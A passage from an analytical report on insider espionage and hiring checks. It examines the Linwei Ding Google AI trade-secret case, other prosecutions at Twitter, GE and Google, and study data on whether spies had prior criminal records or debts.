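The government's other argument relied on the downloads of December 2023, when Ding was certainly courting state bodies. If moving the files to his own computer was also theft, the act and the intent would have occurred at the same time. Chhabria replied that Ding had already stolen the files, and that copying them to a different medium was not a second theft. He added that prosecutors had not presented the downloads to the jury as a theft. The downloads also fell outside the period charged in the indictment, which had ended almost eight months earlier.

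Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage on 20 August. In his order, as MLex quotes it, he addressed timing but also found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in it. It is less clear whether Ding's later wish to make money from the state would have been enough for a conviction if he had held it while he was stealing. Chhabria had read "benefit" broadly in a 2025 ruling, and a government that buys a supercomputer based on stolen designs arguably gains something even if it pays for it.

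According to Miller (2026), in *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, the order described the case as "the rare criminal trial" in which prosecutors won a conviction without enough evidence on one element of the offense. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria called Ding's methods "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) conclude in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can weaken the proof of intent to help a foreign state. Ineptitude is weaker evidence about whether someone was recruited, because a foreign service can recruit clumsy people too.

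### The sentence, the appeal and the sanctions

On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports that Ding must also repay nearly $190,000 and pay a $2,500 fine. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the same prison term but puts the fine at $25,000. In October, Ding was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

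The State Department announced sanctions on five Chinese entities on 19 October: Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment vehicles connected with MiraclePlus. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) also reports the sanctions. Rongshu, the company that was trying to recruit Ding when the uploads began, is not among the five.

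The State Department imposed the sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which it described as covering foreigners who commit or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. A private start-up and its private investors can meet that description without any government backing, so the sanctions don't necessarily mean that the US government had established a link to the Chinese state. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) describes Ding as convicted of economic espionage, but he had been acquitted of that charge two months earlier.

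### What the checks would have found

If Google had vetted Ding in May 2019 as a nuclear plant vets its staff, it would probably have found nothing to disqualify him. He applied under his own name, and his recent employers were well-known companies that could confirm his jobs. He had lived in the United States since about 2010, long enough to have the seven years of American credit history that the nuclear rule calls for. The public accounts of the case mention no earlier arrest, bad debt or false degree. A bank's search for convictions would presumably also have found none. A broker's question about outside businesses would have uncovered nothing, because his first known contact with the recruiter came fifteen months later.

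This is an inference, because no public source gives the result of a background check on Ding. The indictment lists Google's badges, network logs, contracts and training, but does not mention a check. But prosecutors spent two years examining Ding's life and told the jury about a fake email address and a voice changer, so they would have had good reason to mention any false credential they found on his Google application. A sentence of less than a year would also be surprising for someone with a serious criminal record.

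Repeating the checks would not have helped. On the nuclear schedule for sensitive jobs, Ding's first three-year recheck would have come due in May 2022, the month of his first upload, and would have shown no change in his record. The next would have come due in May 2025, more than a year after his indictment. On the ordinary five-year schedule, his first recheck would have been in May 2024, after he had left.

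Continuous vetting would also have been too late. No police force is known to have taken an interest in Ding until Google contacted the FBI, so the company would already have known about the case when an automatic alert reported his arrest in March 2024.

A financial check would have found little more. Prosecutors portrayed Ding as greedy and ambitious, but nobody suggested he was in debt. Rongshu's offer could have brought him a second salary, but his credit report would not have shown that income. The public record does not make clear how much Rongshu actually paid him.

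Questions and observation during employment had a better chance of catching Ding. Google's employment contract already barred work in a competing business, and a yearly form asking about outside jobs would have forced him to disclose Rongshu or lie. He would probably have lied, as he did when Fuller asked him directly. A false answer would have given Google a simple reason to dismiss him, but only once someone had discovered the truth some other way.

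Ding was also in China for almost five months from October 2022. Google told employees to report remote work from abroad, and it automatically limited network access from China. The public record does not show what Ding told his manager about this trip, or whether he was on leave. At a nuclear plant, a supervisor who saw an employee too rarely to assess him would have had to interview him, which might have led to awkward questions. But observation by colleagues works only if they are willing to report each other, and the colleague who scanned Ding's badge helped him despite knowing that he was away and pretending not to be.

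MiraclePlus had the best opportunity to do an ordinary reference check. If the intern had phoned Google's head office and asked for the vice president, instead of writing to the Gmail address, Google might have learned about Zhisuan in August 2023. But American vetting rules don't govern how a Chinese investor checks a founder's references.

### What was visible in public

Until late 2023, most of the evidence of Ding's work outside Google was in private messages, investor meetings and pitch documents. Several investment firms in Beijing knew that a Google engineer was raising money, but Google had no obvious way to find out. Ding registered his company in Shanghai in October 2023. A search of Chinese business records for his name might have found it, but few employers run such searches on their staff.

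The clearest public sign appeared on 25 November 2023, when MiraclePlus published an account of its investor day. In it, MiraclePlus named Ding, described Zhisuan's business, and boasted that he had built a computing platform at Google. Fuller questioned him thirteen days later. A search for his name in Chinese would probably have shown that he was lying when he said he had no other job, and Google could have examined his older uploads before he copied them to his own computer.

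Even then, the search would have come seven months after the last of the main uploads. Ding sought publicity only once he had something to sell, and nothing known to have been public before May 2023 would have warned Google in time to prevent those uploads. Checking open sources could still have shortened the time Ding kept his access and prepared to leave.

### Was Ding recruited by a state?

The argument that Ding was recruited rests mainly on his last months at Google, when he applied to a talent programme, cited Chinese national policy to investors and sought state customers. The Justice Department said the trial evidence showed that he intended to help two government-controlled entities, one with a supercomputer and the other with custom AI chips. If either entity had accepted his help and begun to direct him, he would have become a state-recruited insider, as Greg Chung did.

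But prosecutors alleged in the indictment only that Ding applied to the talent programme, not that it accepted him. Li, the recruiter, offered him jobs at companies, and Rongshu was a private start-up with a commercial reason to want a Google engineer. Prosecutors described contacts with state bodies in which Ding was looking for money and customers. Nobody has publicly identified a handler, an instruction to steal, or a payment from the government.

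Some evidence is also not public. Chhabria had kept Ding's FBI interview out of the trial, though he considered admitting it after the defence accused Google and the government of working together. American intelligence agencies may also know things about Ding's contacts that prosecutors could not or would not use in court. An acquittal for lack of proof doesn't rule out a connection to a state, but it gives no reason to assume one.

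The public evidence suggests that Ding, who had an apparently clean record, stole for his own career and company. His case is still useful for judging the checks, because they would have found the same record if an intelligence service had sent him. It also shows that an employee can begin stealing three years after joining. But it cannot show that foreign states choose people with clean records, because no state is known to have chosen Ding.

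## What do other prosecutions at technology firms show?

Prosecutors have tied some other insiders to a foreign government much more firmly than they tied Linwei Ding. In the two clearest cases, at Twitter and GE Aviation, people working for a foreign state approached employees after they had been hired. Every case in which we know how the insider was discovered came to light through an FBI investigation, a warning from outside or the firm's own monitoring, and none through a criminal or credit check.

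### Employees with a known handler

Twitter hired Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen, in 2013 to look after prominent users in the Middle East. In June 2014 he arranged an office tour for some Saudi entrepreneurs and met Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, now the Saudi crown prince. The joint appendix in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Abouammo v. United States* (2026) reprints an appeals court's account of what followed. Binasaker first made requests that were a normal part of Abouammo's job, such as getting the prince's account verified. In December 2014 he gave Abouammo a luxury watch, which Abouammo later tried to sell for $42,000. They also discussed @mujtahidd, an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption.

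Abouammo then repeatedly looked up the email address and phone number behind the account. In February 2015, Binasaker wired $100,000 to a bank account in Lebanon that Abouammo had recently opened in his father's name. Two more $100,000 payments followed after Abouammo left Twitter that May. A credit check on Abouammo would very likely have missed this money because the account was in Lebanon and under another person's name.

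Abouammo told the FBI that he had also introduced a colleague, Ali Alzabarah, to Saudi officials. Alzabarah met Binasaker in May 2015 and then looked up @mujtahidd repeatedly. Late that year Twitter received a warning that Saudi operatives had groomed him. When the company questioned him, he fled with his family to Saudi Arabia and took a job at the prince's foundation. FBI agents did not visit Abouammo until October 2018. While they waited downstairs, he created a false invoice to explain the money.

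In 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo of fraud, money laundering, falsifying a record and acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government. The foreign-agent charge, under section 951 of title 18, fits a state-recruited insider better than an economic espionage charge does. Prosecutors must show that the defendant agreed to act under the direction or control of a foreign government or official, and did so without notifying the Attorney General. They do not have to show that anyone took a trade secret, so the charge suited a case about Twitter users' private details. An AI lab could face a similar case, because a hostile government might want to know what its critics tell a chatbot.

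The proof against Abouammo was partly circumstantial, even though his handler and the payments were known. Investigators never recovered the WhatsApp messages between the two men, and the trial judge found no direct evidence that Abouammo had passed on what he looked up.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the former Twitter employee's convictions in December 2024 but vacated his 42-month sentence. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction for falsifying a record because prosecutors had tried him in California for something he did in Seattle (Raymond, 2026, *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*). The justices sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit (U.S. Supreme Court). They ruled on where the government could bring that charge, not on whether he had worked for Saudi Arabia.

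The handler in the GE Aviation case, Yanjun Xu, was a professional intelligence officer. He had joined China's Ministry of State Security in 2003 and rose to a senior post in its Jiangsu provincial branch, collecting foreign aviation technology. The appeals judge Davis (2024) describes his methods in *United States v. Xu*. Between 2013 and 2018, Xu and his colleagues invited experts from companies including Honeywell, Boeing and the French engine maker Safran to give talks in China. Xu told Chinese specialists beforehand what technology he wanted. The specialists met the visitor, then assessed how useful the talk had been and what to ask for next.

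The GE engineer who accepted such an invitation in 2017 told the organisers that he could not share GE's proprietary information. But he didn't tell GE about the invitation, and before the trip he copied five export-controlled training files to his own computer. He received $3,500 for his expenses and the talk. After the FBI began investigating the trip and interviewed him that November, he agreed to cooperate in return for not being prosecuted. By the time Xu arranged to meet him in Europe, the engineer was following the FBI's instructions.

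Xu was also placing a recruit, Ji Chaoqun, who joined the US Army in 2016 through a programme for foreigners with useful skills such as fluent Chinese. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Ji planned to obtain citizenship quickly and then a top-secret clearance. He told an undercover FBI agent that he had access to military bases. Ji targeted the army rather than a technology firm, but his case shows that Chinese intelligence has tried to place recruits inside organisations as well as turn existing employees.

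A court sentenced Xu to twenty years. President Biden's *Executive Grant of Clemency* (2024) cut the term short in the "national interest". Fox News reports that Xu and Ji went free in a prisoner exchange that brought three Americans home from China.

### State support but no known order to steal

Xiaoqing Zheng, the General Electric engineer whom the Thousand Talents Program selected in 2012, had open dealings with Chinese local governments. He worked on steam turbine seals at GE Power, a different division from the one Xu targeted. According to *United States v. Zheng* (Nardini, 2024), the appeals court's opinion in his case, he started two companies in China to make turbine seals, one of them in partnership with a nephew. In messages from 2016, the nephew wrote that a provincial committee had approved a 50 million direct investment they had applied for, and that the governor would visit.

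Zheng told GE about one of the companies. In January 2016 he declared on a conflict-of-interest form that he and his brothers had registered a small firm in China to supply parts for civil aircraft engines. GE took more than nine months to reply that it saw no immediate conflict. It let him continue but warned him to keep its intellectual property out of his outside work. His disclosure was incomplete. A business proposal for a company he managed listed seals for steam and gas turbines first, which was much closer to his job at GE.

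The FBI provided the lead that exposed Zheng. In November 2017 its Cincinnati office learned, during "an unrelated investigation", that he had given a talk at a university in Nanjing. GE then searched his work computer and found more than 400 encrypted files. GE's head of cyber security had never before seen an employee encrypt files on a company machine, yet nobody had noticed the encryption until the FBI called. GE installed monitoring software, and in July 2018 it recorded Zheng hiding 40 design files inside a picture of a sunrise, which he emailed to himself under the subject line "nice view".

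Nardini does not identify the unrelated investigation, but it may well have been the one into Xu. Zheng gave his talk at the same Nanjing university that invited the GE Aviation engineer, the FBI interviewed that engineer in the same month, and prosecutors brought the case against Xu in Cincinnati. If it was the Xu investigation, a single counterintelligence investigation led to both GE insiders.

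The jury convicted Zheng of conspiring to commit economic espionage, and in August 2024 the appeals court upheld the verdict and his two-year sentence. The court held that prosecutors did not have to prove that a foreign government had coordinated the theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-GE Engineer's Economic Espionage Conviction Withstands Appeal* (2024). Judge Chhabria later held the same. Zheng was seeking government money for his companies two years before he sent himself the sunrise image, whereas in Ding's case the evidence of state ties came after the main thefts.

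Talent programmes can also obtain company documents through the application process. Yu Long, who worked at United Technologies' research centre, expressed interest in Thousand Talents in 2013. ITIF reports that the Chinese side asked for documents from Long's work there to support the application's claims. In November 2014 the authorities arrested Long, who was trying to fly to China with papers on the engines of the F-22 and F-35 fighters. Long pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal trade secrets, knowing the theft would benefit a foreign government or one of its instrumentalities or agents.

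Xiaorong You gave her employers written assurances that did not protect their trade secrets. When she left Coca-Cola in August 2017, she signed a statement that she had kept no confidential information. The same month, she photographed trade secrets on a computer screen, which left no file transfer for the company to detect. She and her Chinese partner company received millions of dollars in Chinese grants for their venture. A jury convicted her of economic espionage in April 2021.

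Lyons (2026), *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, describes the theft of source code from American Superconductor, a Massachusetts maker of wind-turbine software. Tom Lyons is a former CIA officer who co-founded a group that helps companies resist economic espionage. Sinovel, a state-backed Chinese turbine manufacturer, provided more than seventy percent of American Superconductor's revenue. In 2011 Sinovel recruited an American Superconductor employee to hand over the code, then stopped paying the company. American Superconductor lost over a billion dollars in market value and about two-thirds of its staff. A US court convicted Sinovel, with a penalty that Lyons puts at $59 million. Sinovel had an obvious commercial motive to steal software it was paying for, and Lyons cites no official who told it to do so.

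### Thefts with no proven state link

In February 2026 a grand jury indicted three engineers from one San Jose household over secrets from Google and another chip designer. Samaneh Ghandali, her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi and her sister Soroor Ghandali all came from Iran. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States v. Ghandali* (2026), covers designs for the processor in Google's Pixel phones, including its security features and machine-learning accelerator. Prosecutors allege that Samaneh sent more than 300 files to a foreign messaging service between August 2021 and July 2023, and that Soroor sent over 35 during a short internship. Khosravi, who worked for the other company, allegedly had copies of Google files on his work laptop.

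Prosecutors charged the three Iranians with trade-secret theft and obstruction, not economic espionage, and named no Iranian official or organisation as a recipient. NDTV still put the accusation of spying in its headline, *3 Iranian techies accused of being spies charged with stealing trade secrets*. Prosecutors do allege that Samaneh photographed about two dozen screens of the other company's material the night before the couple flew to Iran in December 2023, and that someone opened most of those pictures there. That would not show that anyone gave them to Iran's government. The three could also have wanted the designs for their own careers at competing firms.

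Khosravi had been a lieutenant in the Iranian army. A foreign-influence check might have flagged that, but Iran conscripts young men, so past service is weak evidence of working for the state now.

Google's monitoring caught both sisters. It detected Soroor copying files to a USB drive in June 2022, and she signed an affidavit that she had deleted everything. Samaneh, who had referred her for the job, kept her access for another year, until Google detected her uploads. She signed a similar affidavit in August 2023. Prosecutors allege that within days she began photographing her husband's screens, so she may have learned from being caught to avoid file transfers.

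An ordinary check with Google could have helped when Samaneh applied for her next job. Google fired her in September 2023, and the FBI searched the family's home in March 2024. Two months later, a third technology company hired her as a security research engineer. A criminal check would probably have found nothing, since nobody had yet charged her. But a nuclear plant would have had to ask Google about any dismissal, because she had worked there within the past year. It is not known whether her new employer asked, or whether Google would have given more than her dates of employment.

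The allegations remain unproven. Khosravi pleaded not guilty in March 2026, and a judge released all three defendants on bond, according to Courthouse News' *Silicon Valley engineer pleads not guilty to stealing trade secrets*. NDTV reports that all three pleaded not guilty.

Lyons counts three major China-linked thefts from Apple's abandoned self-driving car project, and he partly blames the espionage for the project's end. He complains that the Justice Department prosecuted the individuals but not the companies that commissioned them. He offers no evidence that a government directed any of the Apple engineers.

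### The cases compared

The table is ordered roughly from the strongest evidence of a state's involvement to the weakest. "None described" means the appeals court or the prosecutors described the person's background without mentioning an earlier crime or money trouble. "Unknown" means the accounts of the case don't settle the point.

| Insider and firm | Route of recruitment | Before or after hiring | Earlier crime or money trouble | What exposed the theft | Status |
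|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmad Abouammo, Twitter | Saudi royal adviser, met through work | After | None described | Unknown; the FBI was investigating by 2018 | Foreign-agent conviction upheld in 2024; one other conviction overturned in 2026 |
| Ali Alzabarah, Twitter | Same adviser, through Abouammo | After | None described | Warning to Twitter | Indicted; fled to Saudi Arabia |
| Engineer, GE Aviation | Invitation on LinkedIn, then Yanjun Xu | After | None described | FBI investigation of his trip | Not prosecuted; Xu freed in 2024 |
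| Xiaoqing Zheng, GE Power | Talent programme and local-government funding | After | None described | FBI tip, then GE's monitoring | Conviction upheld in 2024 |
| Yu Long, United Technologies | Applied to talent programme | Apparently after | Unknown | Unknown; arrested while leaving for China | Pleaded guilty |
| Xiaorong You, Coca-Cola and Eastman | Chinese company offering talent-programme money | After joining Coca-Cola, before joining Eastman | Unknown | Unknown | Convicted in 2021 |
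| Employee, American Superconductor | State-backed customer | After | Unknown | Unknown | Sinovel convicted; employee's status unknown |
| Ghandali sisters and Khosravi, Google and others | No recruiter identified | Unknown | None described | Google's monitoring | Awaiting trial when last reported, in March 2026 |
| Engineers, Apple car project | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Prosecuted; outcomes unknown |

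The recruitment dates are more useful than the column on crime and debt. Abouammo, Alzabarah and the two GE engineers had no known contact with their recruiters until they were already employees. As far as anyone knows, a check at hiring would have missed all four, even if it had covered foreign ties as well as crime and debt.

The Google case may be different. Prosecutors allege that getting jobs at technology companies was part of the family's scheme, and that the conspiracy began no later than August 2021. Samaneh had been a full-time employee for two years by then, but Soroor and Khosravi started their jobs in the spring of 2022. If the allegation is true, those two were already planning to steal when their employers vetted them. Khosravi had applied to Google more than forty times since January 2019 without being hired, but that is easier to explain by a wish to work where his wife worked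 than by espionage.

### Why a state's part is hard to prove

Two failed prosecutions of state-owned companies show that state ownership proves little in court. In one, the Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua was charged in 2018 with conspiring to steal memory-chip designs from the American manufacturer Micron. Its Taiwanese partner, United Microelectronics, pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. In February 2024 Judge Maxine Chesney, sitting without a jury, acquitted Fujian Jinhua. Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024) reports that she ruled orally and that her one-page order did not explain her reasons. Lyons, testifying two years later, described the transfer to Fujian Jinhua as a fact and did not mention the acquittal.

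In the Pangang case, prosecutors alleged that Chinese officials had wanted a better way of making titanium dioxide, a white pigment, since the early 1990s. The officials enlisted Walter Liew, an engineer in California, who recruited DuPont employees to steal the company's process. Between 1998 and 2011, Liew allegedly signed contracts worth about $28 million with the state-owned Pangang Group. A jury convicted him under the Economic Espionage Act in 2014, and he was sentenced to fifteen years in prison.

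The case against Pangang itself did not reach trial until July 2026. According to the law firm Sidley's summary, *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026), the company first disputed whether prosecutors had properly served it with a summons, then argued that it was close enough to the Chinese state to be immune from prosecution. The Ninth Circuit rejected the immunity argument twice. The immunity statute requires direct majority ownership by the foreign state, a stricter test than the espionage law's definition of an "instrumentality". Pangang's ties to the state could therefore support the espionage charge even though they did not make the company immune.

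About a week into the trial, the government dropped the charges "with prejudice", so it cannot bring them again. It gave no explanation. Sidley suggests that decades-old conduct in another country was hard to prove, which is plausible, but prosecutors might also have had diplomatic reasons or a problem with a witness. Neither the dismissal nor Chesney's unexplained acquittal is a finding that China had no part in the thefts.

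Both cases concerned companies, and prosecutors must infer a company's intentions from contracts and the conduct of officials abroad. An individual engineer is easier to arrest and search, but prosecutors may still be unable to get the evidence they need about a foreign government. Abouammo's handler left a trail of wire transfers and emails. Xu carried his phones to Belgium, where police seized them, though someone remotely wiped one soon afterwards. If Xu had stayed in Nanjing, the court might have had evidence only that an engineer gave a paid talk and copied some training files.

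### Why court records say little about vetting

No earlier crime or debt appears in the cases of the best-documented insiders in the table, but that is weak evidence that they had none. Judges generally keep a defendant's past crimes from the jury, and an appeals court reviewing the verdict has little reason to mention them. Probation officers report on a defendant's criminal history and finances before sentencing, but their reports are confidential.

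Court papers seldom describe the employer's background check. A company's information counts as a trade secret only if the company took reasonable measures to protect it, so prosecutors list those measures. In the Ghandali indictment, they list locked floors, multifactor authentication, monitoring of file transfers, confidentiality agreements and training, but not criminal or credit checks. The indictment therefore doesn't show whether Google ran those checks and found nothing or didn't run them.

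Court files also leave out rejected applicants, which partly explains why these cases include no recruits exposed by vetting. An employer's hiring files could show how often checks found false job histories or past thefts, but they would rarely show whether a rejected applicant worked for a foreign state.

### Thefts that never reach a court

Lyons says that most economic espionage is never reported. A public company may keep quiet because it fears for its share price or worries about questions over its management, and a firm that sells in China risks losing that market. Smaller firms may be unable to afford the investigation. A company that does report a case must support a prosecution that could last years, and it receives no share of the criminal fine.

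Losses from theft also usually stay out of company accounts. Under accounting rules, American companies must disclose a loss only when it is probable and they can estimate its size, and it is hard to estimate what a stolen design will be worth to a competitor five years later.

Lyons says the Justice Department brings ten to twenty economic-espionage cases each year, compared with "thousands of incidents". On those figures, at most about one incident in a hundred leads to a prosecution. He gives convincing reasons why companies don't report incidents, but his larger number is an informed guess, with no survey or count to support it. His organisation also has an interest in the problem looking big, since it advises companies and wants Congress to reward them for reporting.

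Other firms don't report insider theft because they never notice it. INSA's *Countering Insider Theft of National Security Technology* (2025), a paper from an association of intelligence and security professionals, finds that small companies and universities are much less aware of insider theft than defence contractors are. Many small companies don't think of themselves as targets, and those that do often can't afford an insider-threat programme. Most of the employers in the table are very large. Google could detect an intern's USB drive because it logged file transfers, and GE could install special software on one engineer's computer. A start-up with no security team could have a valuable training method stolen without the theft ever appearing in court records.

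A few famous prosecutions can also give a false picture of how recruitment works. Both GE cases involved the same university in Nanjing, but Chinese universities or professors were involved in just over 60, or about seven percent, of the 865 Chinese espionage and illegal-export cases in a review that INSA cites.

### What can be inferred about the recruits who were missed

The prosecutions show that foreign states have recruited current employees at large technology firms, but they are not enough to determine what share of recruits have clean records or how many recruits a lab should expect.

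These prosecutions probably also make planted agents look rarer than they are. The FBI found the GE insiders through their trips and talks in China, and Google found the Ghandali sisters through their file transfers. An agent whom an intelligence service trained before placing would have been taught to avoid both. So Martin and Mercer's finding that insiders more often turn after joining may partly reflect who gets caught.

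Recruits who steal without copying files are probably under-represented too. Samaneh Ghandali and You used cameras, and investigators learned this only after other evidence had led them to the pair. A researcher who remembers a training method and describes it over dinner leaves even less evidence.

It is harder to say whether missed recruits have cleaner records than caught ones. A careful intelligence service would probably prefer someone with no convictions or debts, who might also attract less attention at work. But a recruit with large debts could go undetected for years at a firm that never checks credit.

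The defendants' nationality is also a poor guide. Xu generally chose people with connections to China, so the pattern partly reflects how Chinese intelligence recruits, but it also partly reflects where investigators looked. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which began in 2018 and produced the Fujian Jinhua case, drew criticism for sweeping up people who had done nothing wrong, and the department ended it in 2022. A company that watched only its Chinese-born engineers would have missed Abouammo, an American citizen in a media job whose handler was Saudi.

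## Do spies have criminal records or money trouble before they are caught?

As far as public accounts show, most American spies had no criminal record before their arrest, and most were not struggling with debt. Researchers found that about a third of one group of spies had debt problems, and about a sixth of another group had a criminal record. A check for debts and convictions therefore has some chance of flagging a spy, but honest people outnumber spies so heavily that nearly everyone it flags will be innocent.

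The best figures come from two studies by PERSEREC, a US Defense Department research centre. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or a related offence. Most of them passed defence secrets to a foreign government, but the group also includes leakers and people who broke export laws. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner et al., 2019) covers 83 people who took Defense Department material without permission, were arrested after November 1985 and were convicted by the end of 2017. Some spies are in both groups, so the two studies are not independent. Both rely mainly on public sources, which often leave out a spy's earlier life.

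### Earlier crimes

In the Defense Department study, 13 of the 83 people (16 percent) had a criminal record, which Jaros and colleagues defined as one serious crime or several lesser ones, not counting the theft itself. A looser measure that included allegations and admissions covered 24 people. The researchers counted anything that happened before the final arrest, so some of these offences may have happened after the person was hired, and a check at hiring would have missed them.

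The 16 percent figure is a poor guide to how many spies a criminal check would catch. Public accounts can omit old convictions, and the government had already vetted many of these spies, which may have kept out applicants with serious records.

An employer needs to know whether insiders have records more often than their honest colleagues do, but the Defense Department study has no honest group for comparison. *Data Security* (Kearns, 2013) provides figures for a rough comparison. More than 30 percent of insiders who sabotaged their employers' computer systems had an earlier arrest, but police arrest about 30 percent of Americans by the age of 23. If a firm's staff resembled the general public, an arrest would be almost useless for predicting who might become a saboteur. Engineers probably have fewer arrests than the public, so an arrest may be somewhat more informative at a technology company.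 But saboteurs often act in anger and may be quite different from someone who quietly copies files for a foreign state.

Foreign intelligence services don't always require a clean past. Kendall Myers had killed a teenage girl in a car accident, and he and his wife, Gwendolyn, had grown marijuana in their basement. According to Herbig, a Cuban intelligence official recruited the couple anyway and told Kendall to find a Washington job with access to secrets. The State Department later cleared him for secret and then top-secret material. The couple spied for Cuba for three decades.

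### Debt and greed

Herbig found reports of debt trouble for 68 of the 209 spies, or 33 percent. For 16 people, an immediate financial crisis seems to have finally pushed them into spying. The real numbers could be higher, because the sources often lack information about a spy's finances. But reporters look for a motive after an arrest, so they are more likely to learn about a spy's debts than about those of an honest colleague.

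Jaros and colleagues found less money trouble. They looked for nine kinds of financial concern, from gambling to unfiled tax returns, and 21 of the 83 people they studied (25 percent) had at least one. Only nine of the 83 were known to be unable or unwilling to pay their debts.

Far more spies were motivated by money than were short of it. Money motivated 37 of the 67 spies who began since 1990 (55 percent) and 136 of all 209 (65 percent). Herbig's summary gives 28 percent for the recent group, but that is a share of all the motives she recorded, and many people had several.

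Studies of other insiders have found a similar gap. CU Times' *Greed most common reason for insider crimes in financial services* (2004) covers a study of insiders who attacked banks and similar firms. Information Age's *Identifying the insiders* describes the psychologist Monica Whitty's research on British cases.

| Group | Acted for money | In money trouble | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 209 American spies | 65% | 33% (trouble with debt) | Herbig |
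| 83 people who took Defense Department material | 48% | 25% (any financial concern) | Jaros and colleagues |
| Insiders in financial services | 81% | 27% (financial difficulty) | CU Times |
| Insiders in British cases | 55% (greed) | 15% (personal hardship) | Information Age |

The definitions differ too much to compare the rows with each other, but in every row the second figure is at most about half the first. Jaros and colleagues concluded that the financial motive in their cases seemed to come from greed rather than debt. Greedy people often pay their bills on time, so a credit report would not flag them.

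Spies' debts may also appear too late for a hiring check. Herbig counted problems from roughly the six months before someone began to spy, which for many was years after they were hired. This is an argument for repeating credit checks, which the NRC plans to stop requiring at power plants.

Looking for secret income has limits too. Of the 172 spies whose earnings Herbig could establish, 94 received nothing. About half of those 94 were caught before they could hand anything over, and another quarter acted out of loyalty to a cause or another country and did not ask for payment.

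### Who approached whom, and when

Most American spies volunteered, whereas the argument against record checks assumes that a foreign state can choose recruits with clean histories. In Herbig's study, 120 people volunteered and 87 were recruited. Friends or relatives brought in 30 of the recruits, and foreign intelligence services approached the other 57, who made up a little over a quarter of everyone in the study. Volunteers also outnumbered recruits in the Defense Department study, by 47 to 24.

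A foreign intelligence service can turn volunteers away, but it can't choose who volunteers. That weakens the idea that states hand-pick people who will pass a check. In practice this may not help an employer much, because the volunteers had usually passed a check already. Of Herbig's 209 spies, 138 held a security clearance when they began spying, so the government had already selected them for clean records.

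Volunteers may be less common at technology companies. The foreign side made the first approach in the best-documented cases there, at Twitter and GE Aviation. Outside recruitment seems fairly unusual among malicious insiders in general. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) counts 157 insiders whom outsiders recruited or induced, 14 percent of a collection of about 1,100. Most of those outsiders may have had no connection to a government.

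The evidence on when insiders decide to act is more consistent. Jaros and colleagues found no sign that 74 of the 83 people they studied (89 percent) had taken a job in order to steal. In the 2013 Insider Data Collection Study from NPSA, the British government's protective security agency, 76 percent of cases were self-initiated, meaning that someone already in the job saw an opportunity and took it, and 6 percent were deliberate infiltration. The remaining 18 percent may include people whom someone else persuaded after they joined.

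Paul Martin, who wrote *I'm Sorry Dave* with Mercer, also holds that most harmful insiders turn after joining. But *An outsider's perspective on insider risk*, a police science magazine's article about his views, supports this with the same 6 percent figure, so it should not count as a second finding. The British study also covered insiders of every kind, not just state recruits.

Carnegie Mellon's studies of intellectual property theft are closer to an AI lab's problem. Its Software Engineering Institute (2011) analysed 50 thefts, and *Insider Theft of Intellectual Property for Business Advantage*, by Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, models how such thefts unfold, based on 35 cases. As the title suggests, those 35 insiders wanted a commercial advantage, much as Linwei Ding did. Collins, Spooner and colleagues (2013), from the same institute, examined thefts involving foreign governments or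 organisations. That category is too broad to isolate state recruits, since a foreign organisation can be an ordinary competitor.

### Ames, Hanssen and Montes

Three of the most damaging American spies of the past half-century passed government vetting, which goes well beyond criminal and credit checks. Their finances differed greatly, and so did the chances of catching them that way.

Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for more than twenty years when he offered his services to the Soviet embassy in Washington in April 1985. The agency had accepted him as a trainee officer despite several minor brushes with the police over alcohol when he was a young man. By 1985 he was in debt after the breakdown of his first marriage. A credit check that spring might have shown the debt, but it would have shown similar debt for many other people going through a divorce.

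Soviet money then ended his money trouble. Ames is one of only four people in Herbig's study who earned a million dollars or more from spying. In 1989 he paid $540,000 in cash for a house, on a salary of less than $70,000. A colleague reported that year that he seemed to be living beyond his means, according to the Senate intelligence committee's 1994 report on the case. The CIA's inquiry moved slowly, and Ames was ready to explain his wealth by saying that his Colombian wife came from a rich family. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. The FBI arrested him in February 1994.

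A check that compared Ames's spending with his salary, and then tested the story that his money came from his wife's family, could have caught him. His case is often cited as proof that financial checks work, but the nuclear industry's credit check does neither of these things, and it would have rated him a better risk after he started spying. Old missed payments can stay on an American credit report for up to seven years, but they would have suggested only that he had recovered from a divorce.

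Unexplained wealth is also less common among spies than that famous case suggests. Herbig found reports of it for 44 of the 209 spies, or 21 percent. Five had bought a house and a vehicle and had also drawn attention to their spending in other ways.

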